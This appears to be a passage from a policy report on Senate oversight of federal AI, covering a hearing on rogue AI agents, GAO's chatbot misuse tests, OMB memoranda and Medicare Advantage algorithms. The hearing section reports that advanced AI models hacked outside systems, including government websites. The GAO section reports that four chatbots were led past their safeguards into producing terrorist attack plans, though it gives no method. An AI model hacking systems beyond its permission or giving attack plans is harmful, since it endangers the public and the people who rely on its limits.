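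The most serious finding came from whistleblowers, who said DOGE staff had copied a database of Americans' Social Security information to a cloud environment without verified security controls. The report cited an internal risk assessment at the agency that put the chance of a breach with catastrophic effects at 35 to 65 percent. The agency said it kept the data secure and knew of no breach. Peters's staff also complained that officials would not say clearly who was in charge of the DOGE teams or what data the teams could see.

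These findings are about access to data more than any particular AI system, but they expose a gap in PREPARED, which relied on contract terms with vendors to protect government data. DOGE's staff worked inside the government, so those terms would not have applied to them. An inquiry by the minority party has an obvious political motive, which is a reason to give more weight to the agency's own risk assessment than to the report's general criticism of DOGE.

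### The hearing on rogue AI agents

By the fall of 2026, some committee members were more worried about the AI that companies were developing than about agencies' purchases. Several companies had disclosed that their most advanced models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites. On September 30, Hawley's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held a hearing on the problem. The committee's website lists the hearing as *Rogue AI* (2026).

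The day before, President Trump had met with AI executives, who signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley, who wanted something a court could enforce, announced a bill that would make companies liable for designing AI recklessly and users liable for deploying it recklessly. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who direct an agent to commit crimes. Hawley said that if an AI product crashes a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

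Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. Hawley's hospital would then have to prove that the company's product had caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. Under a recklessness standard, it would generally have to prove that the company had ignored a serious risk. Ohm also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals.

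Ohm's argument is relevant to the older complaint that rules for AI go out of date. Courts already apply general principles of liability to new products, he said, and could do the same for AI without Congress describing the technology in detail. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company worth less than the damage it causes may be unable to pay.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposed earlier checks, with mandatory evaluations built into AI development and companies' internal use of AI. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. These records could help a hospital's lawyers find out what an agent had done and why, so his proposal would also make liability easier to enforce.

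The other Republicans mostly put competition with China first. Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies share information and report incidents. Her questions suggest some Republican interest in rules less strict than Hawley's.

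Democrats favored mandatory safety standards and reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a separate bill, which he had written with Hawley, to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

The argument about China is strongest against rules that would delay American companies while their Chinese competitors faced no such delay. It is weaker against liability for recklessness, since careful companies would lose little. An American AI agent that shuts down an American bank also does not help the country compete. But if companies could not predict what courts would consider reckless, even careful ones might hold back useful products.

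Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was already meeting with members of both parties. The full committee's chair could have tried to compel Altman's testimony with a subpoena. The committee would have a harder time turning Hawley's liability proposal into law, because other committees generally handle rules for commercial AI.

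### GAO's chatbot test and Hassan's plans

Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair, has started with a similar concern. She asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI, and GAO published the results on November 18, 2026. Its investigators had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story (Mascaro, 2026), reports that all four produced plans for attacks in the United States, each in less than 12 hours. Two planned bombings meant to kill many people, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid. The plans included specific targets, times and methods.

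GAO concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. The companies largely replied that they were continuing to improve their safeguards.

The tests are good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards on all four products, but weaker evidence of how much more dangerous the chatbots make an attacker. Measuring that would require comparing people who used a chatbot with similar people who had only a search engine, and having experts judge whether their plans would work. Even with a written plan, an attacker must still obtain weapons and avoid the police. The tests took place in the spring, so the companies may have fixed some of the weaknesses since.

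Hassan called the threat "no longer theoretical" and said that one of her first hearings as chair would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. She will have more power to follow up than Peters had in his DOGE inquiry. If the committee keeps its current rules, she can subpoena an AI company's test results without Republican consent. Other Democrats are also planning investigations, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks their announcements in categories including AI companies, government technology, and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security.

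### The proposal for a select committee

Some senators want AI to have its own committee. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Senate creates a select committee for a particular subject and decides its powers.

The idea became part of the contest for Senate majority leader after the November election. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and urged the Senate to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He also called for outside evaluation of AI models and asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. Van Hollen answered four days later with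 a different plan, which called for a bipartisan joint committee of senators and House members and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026).

A single panel could build technical staff and stop AI bills from being split among committees that each see part of the problem. It could also add another layer of hearings without making any bill easier to pass. The effect on the Homeland Security Committee would depend on whether the new panel could send its own bills to the floor. Hickenlooper said it could "complement" existing committees, and his letter did not mention federal agencies' own use of AI. Under his plan, Hassan's committee would probably keep its bills on how the government buys and uses AI and share hearings on dangerous commercial models with the new panel.

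## What the record shows: White House guidance, compliance and investigations

The AI in Government Act required OMB to send agencies a memorandum on AI by September 2021. Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act in 2022, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. OMB published a draft in November 2023, within days of an executive order from President Biden that also called for the memorandum, and issued the final version in March 2024, two and a half years late. The order appears to have prompted OMB to act more quickly than the two statutes had.

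That delay weakens the case for more legislation, because a legal deadline did little when the White House had other priorities. Events after the change of president are a better test of whether a law protects safeguards.

### What survived the change of president

The first memorandum, M-24-10, is OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect agency actions under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The comparison below uses the copy of M-25-21 in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

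| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer in each agency | Required | Required | Presidential choice |
| AI use-case inventory | Required, with details of risks | Required, with details left to later instructions | Advancing American AI Act |
| Public compliance plan | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 | AI in Government Act |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring of risky systems | Comply by December 2024 or stop using the system | Comply by April 2026 or stop using the system | Presidential choice |
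| Notice to people whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Required | Dropped | Presidential choice |
| Option to have a human decide instead | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots | Presidential choice |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" | Presidential choice |
| Waivers by the Chief AI Officer | Allowed, with reasons to OMB | Allowed, with reasons to OMB | Presidential choice |

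The Trump administration kept all the duties based in statute and several that Congress had never required. It kept the requirement for Chief AI Officers, although Biden's order had created it and the AI LEAD Act had failed. It also kept the rule that an agency must stop using a risky system that does not meet the minimum safeguards. People who think new laws are unnecessary can point to these examples, because a government that uses a lot of AI needs someone to manage it, whichever party is in power.

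The notice requirement is the best example on the other side. Under M-24-10, an agency that used AI to deny someone benefits generally had to tell the person that AI had played a part. M-25-21 dropped that requirement, so the person may still be able to appeal but may not know that AI was involved. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have made the requirement harder to drop.

Congress had some influence on the wording. Friedler and Selbst argue that the new administration could not remove civil rights from the memorandum entirely, because the AI in Government Act and Trump's own 2020 executive order mention them. But OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias", along with the instruction to reduce harmful disparities that are not already illegal. The memorandum now asks for "appropriate mitigations", a term loose enough to let agencies do little. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while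 working at the White House, so she has a reason to see its influence as lasting. But the two texts have the same structure and share many requirements, which supports Friedler and Selbst's main point.

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both list uses of AI that OMB presumes to be risky, such as certain law enforcement tools. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a listed system, and the officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees it only on request. OMB also dropped election systems and many education uses from the list, and exempted limited pilot programs from the minimum safeguards.

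OMB now calls the risky category high-impact AI, and defines it with much the same "principal basis" test as PREPARED. Much depends on how agencies interpret that phrase. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). That may well be right for a tool that summarizes résumés. But if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact even when a human makes the final decision.

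The administration said it issued the new policies to speed up AI adoption. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in an announcement from the White House (2025). M-25-21 is about a third shorter than the guidance it replaced, at roughly 9,700 words instead of 14,700. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to document their safeguards, 16 months after the original deadline, so some risky systems may have run for much longer without safeguards.

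### Rules for buying AI

The Advancing American AI Act required OMB to develop, by December 2023, a way to keep AI contracts in line with its guidance. OMB did so in September 2024 with memorandum M-24-18, which AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024) reproduces. OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which it issued on the same day as M-25-21. In the replacement, the new administration cited the same section of the act as its authority.

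Both versions of the contract rules cover privacy, data ownership and civil rights, because Congress had named those subjects. Both also bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies monitor a system's performance regularly. When an agency tests a system independently, it must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see, so that the vendor can't tune its product to pass the test.

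The two memos differ more on existing contracts and on discrimination. M-24-18 gave agencies about two months, until December 1, 2024, to bring existing contracts for risky AI into compliance. M-25-22 applies only to new solicitations and to contract renewals from about October 2025, so an agency with a long contract could wait years before having to comply. M-24-18 also told agencies to obtain the results of vendors' bias tests where appropriate, and included detailed terms for facial recognition and other biometric systems. M-25-22 has no equivalent bias-testing term and promises a separate "playbook" on biometrics. It also adds a preference for American-made AI.

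Both memoranda also clarify the act's exemption for common commercial products that contain AI. An agency must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects grammar is probably exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI features probably is not.

More rules have followed without a new act of Congress. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration made changes some industry groups had requested before issuing AI-specific buying terms, which took effect on October 19, 2026.

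### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump acted without Congress to set rules for the large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. His executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

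OMB turned the order into contract terms less than five months later. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a document describing the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
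- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Agencies may ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests and the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers. They should make the relevant terms a condition of payment so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying policies. They also have to change existing contracts where practicable, before they extend them at the latest.

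OMB thus quickly imposed documentation terms similar to some of PREPARED's without a new law, but with weak checks. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its light scrutiny of existing contracts. Neutrality is also hard to test. An agency can count how many valid benefit claims a tool refuses, but officials may disagree about whether a model's answer on abortion or immigration is balanced.

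The order should also trouble anyone who shares Paul's worry about government pressure on speech. The government is entitled to choose products for its own employees, but a company that sells the same model to everyone might also change the model's answers for the public to keep a federal contract. Peters had argued that federal purchasing power could spread good standards through the market, but it can also spread whatever standards a president prefers.

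M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 remain in force in late 2026. M-26-04 lapses on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, and the section of the Advancing American AI Act underlying M-25-22 expires later that month. Under the AI in Government Act, OMB must next update M-25-21 by about April 2027.

### Whether agencies comply

Agencies have generally produced the inventories that Congress asked for, but these have often been incomplete or inaccurate. GAO's largest review, published in December 2023, covered 23 major agencies, excluding the Department of Defense. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as not stating a system's stage of development.

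GAO also found that the government had not met other legal duties on AI. OMB had not yet issued its final guidance, and the Office of Personnel Management had not met the AI in Government Act's requirements for an AI job series and staffing forecasts. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Because agencies had failed to carry out fairly simple instructions, it is doubtful that they would have done well with the much longer list of duties in PREPARED.

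The inventories have grown quickly since then. OMB's combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 uses when it appeared that December, and later additions took it past 2,100. GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies in a July 2025 report on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Those agencies' total AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

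Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies GAO interviewed for that report said existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could be an obstacle to using generative AI. That supports the case for fewer rules. But the ninefold rise in generative AI uses came in the year OMB issued its stricter memorandum, so the safeguards cannot have blocked adoption altogether. Better record-keeping may account for some of the increase.

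In September 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements across laws, executive orders and guidance. A new statute that only added requirements could make compliance worse, but one that replaced overlapping instructions might help.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security, much of which the committee oversees, uses AI in some of the government's most sensitive work, including border checks and investigations. Its 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses and identified 39 as affecting people's rights or safety.

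GAO examined the department's AI for cybersecurity in February 2024. The inventory at the time listed two such uses, and officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. The other was a tool that finds personal information in cybersecurity data so that staff can remove it. GAO found that the department had fully carried out four of 11 recommended practices for managing the tool. The department had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable. It agreed with GAO's eight recommendations.

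One tool is weak evidence about the other systems in the inventory, but an error in a list of two suggests that nobody was checking entries carefully. PREPARED's documentation rules might not have fixed this problem, because a privacy filter might not have counted as high-risk.

In a broader review in January 2025, the department's inspector general credited the department with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing AI policies, but found that it needed to do more to ensure appropriate use of AI. The department accepted all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations. As GAO's findings also showed, the department had set up offices and policies faster than it had checked individual systems.

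The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, updated in October 2026, lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Experts have warned about this provision. An earlier department policy, from 2023, ruled out using AI for indiscriminate mass surveillance, and a ban like that is much weaker if one official can waive it.

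OMB's memo M-25-21 places some limits on waivers. An officer who waives a minimum safeguard must do so for a specific system, give a written reason based on a risk assessment, and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows. But these limits apply only to OMB's safeguards, and a department can still relax any additional bans it has set itself.

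The clearest advantage of legislation in the record is that an agency official cannot waive a statutory ban unless Congress allows it. PREPARED would not have allowed waivers of its three bans. This also suggests that a short statute with a few firm prohibitions could achieve more than a long one full of procedures, and would cost agencies less to follow.

### The Medicare Advantage investigation

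Even perfect rules for agencies would leave out many harmful uses of AI, including some the government pays for. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then chaired by Richard Blumenthal, examined one such use in an October 2024 majority staff report on Medicare Advantage plans. These are private health plans that the government pays to cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare, mainly Americans aged 65 and over.

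The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. It studied prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. The investigators focused on post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility to recover from a fall or a stroke.

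UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute requests rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for weeks at a time, rose by 54 percent from 2020 to 2022. CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care was fairly steady, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent from 2019 to 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused post-acute requests at about three times their overall rate, and Humana refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

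The documents also showed that the insurers were adopting automation during these years. In one UnitedHealthcare test, an automated tool sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the company's meeting minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed.

This suggests, but does not show, that algorithms caused the overall rise. The subcommittee did not compare similar patients whose requests were handled with and without an automated tool. Insurers had also relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point. A refusal is not always a mistake, since some patients can recover as well at home. To separate these explanations, investigators would need individual case files, the tool's recommendation in each case, and an independent doctor's opinion of whether the patient needed the care.

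UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterized its practices and ignored Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. CVS and Humana also disputed how the report presented their use of prior authorization. The Medicare criteria could explain why refusals were more common for post-acute care, but they do not obviously explain why UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate doubled in two years.

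None of Peters's three bills would have covered these tools. The government was buying health coverage, and the insurers chose their own software to manage it. OMB's procurement memoranda have the same gap, because they exempt AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract does not call for it.

Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and an algorithm that ignores those circumstances cannot be the sole basis for a refusal. The subcommittee's figures end in 2022, so they cannot show whether these rules worked. Its report urged the Medicare agency to collect refusal rates by type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and make sure that predictive software does not unduly influence human reviewers. Collecting refusal rates may be the most useful of these steps, because it would reveal a sudden rise in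 refusals whether software or people had caused it.

The Medicare agency has since moved toward using such tools itself, announcing in June 2025 a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare, to start in six states in January 2026. The companies running the reviews receive a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to refuse care, although a clinician must make the final decision on any refusal. Because these companies review claims on the government's behalf, rules for federal AI are much more likely to apply to them than to the private insurers.
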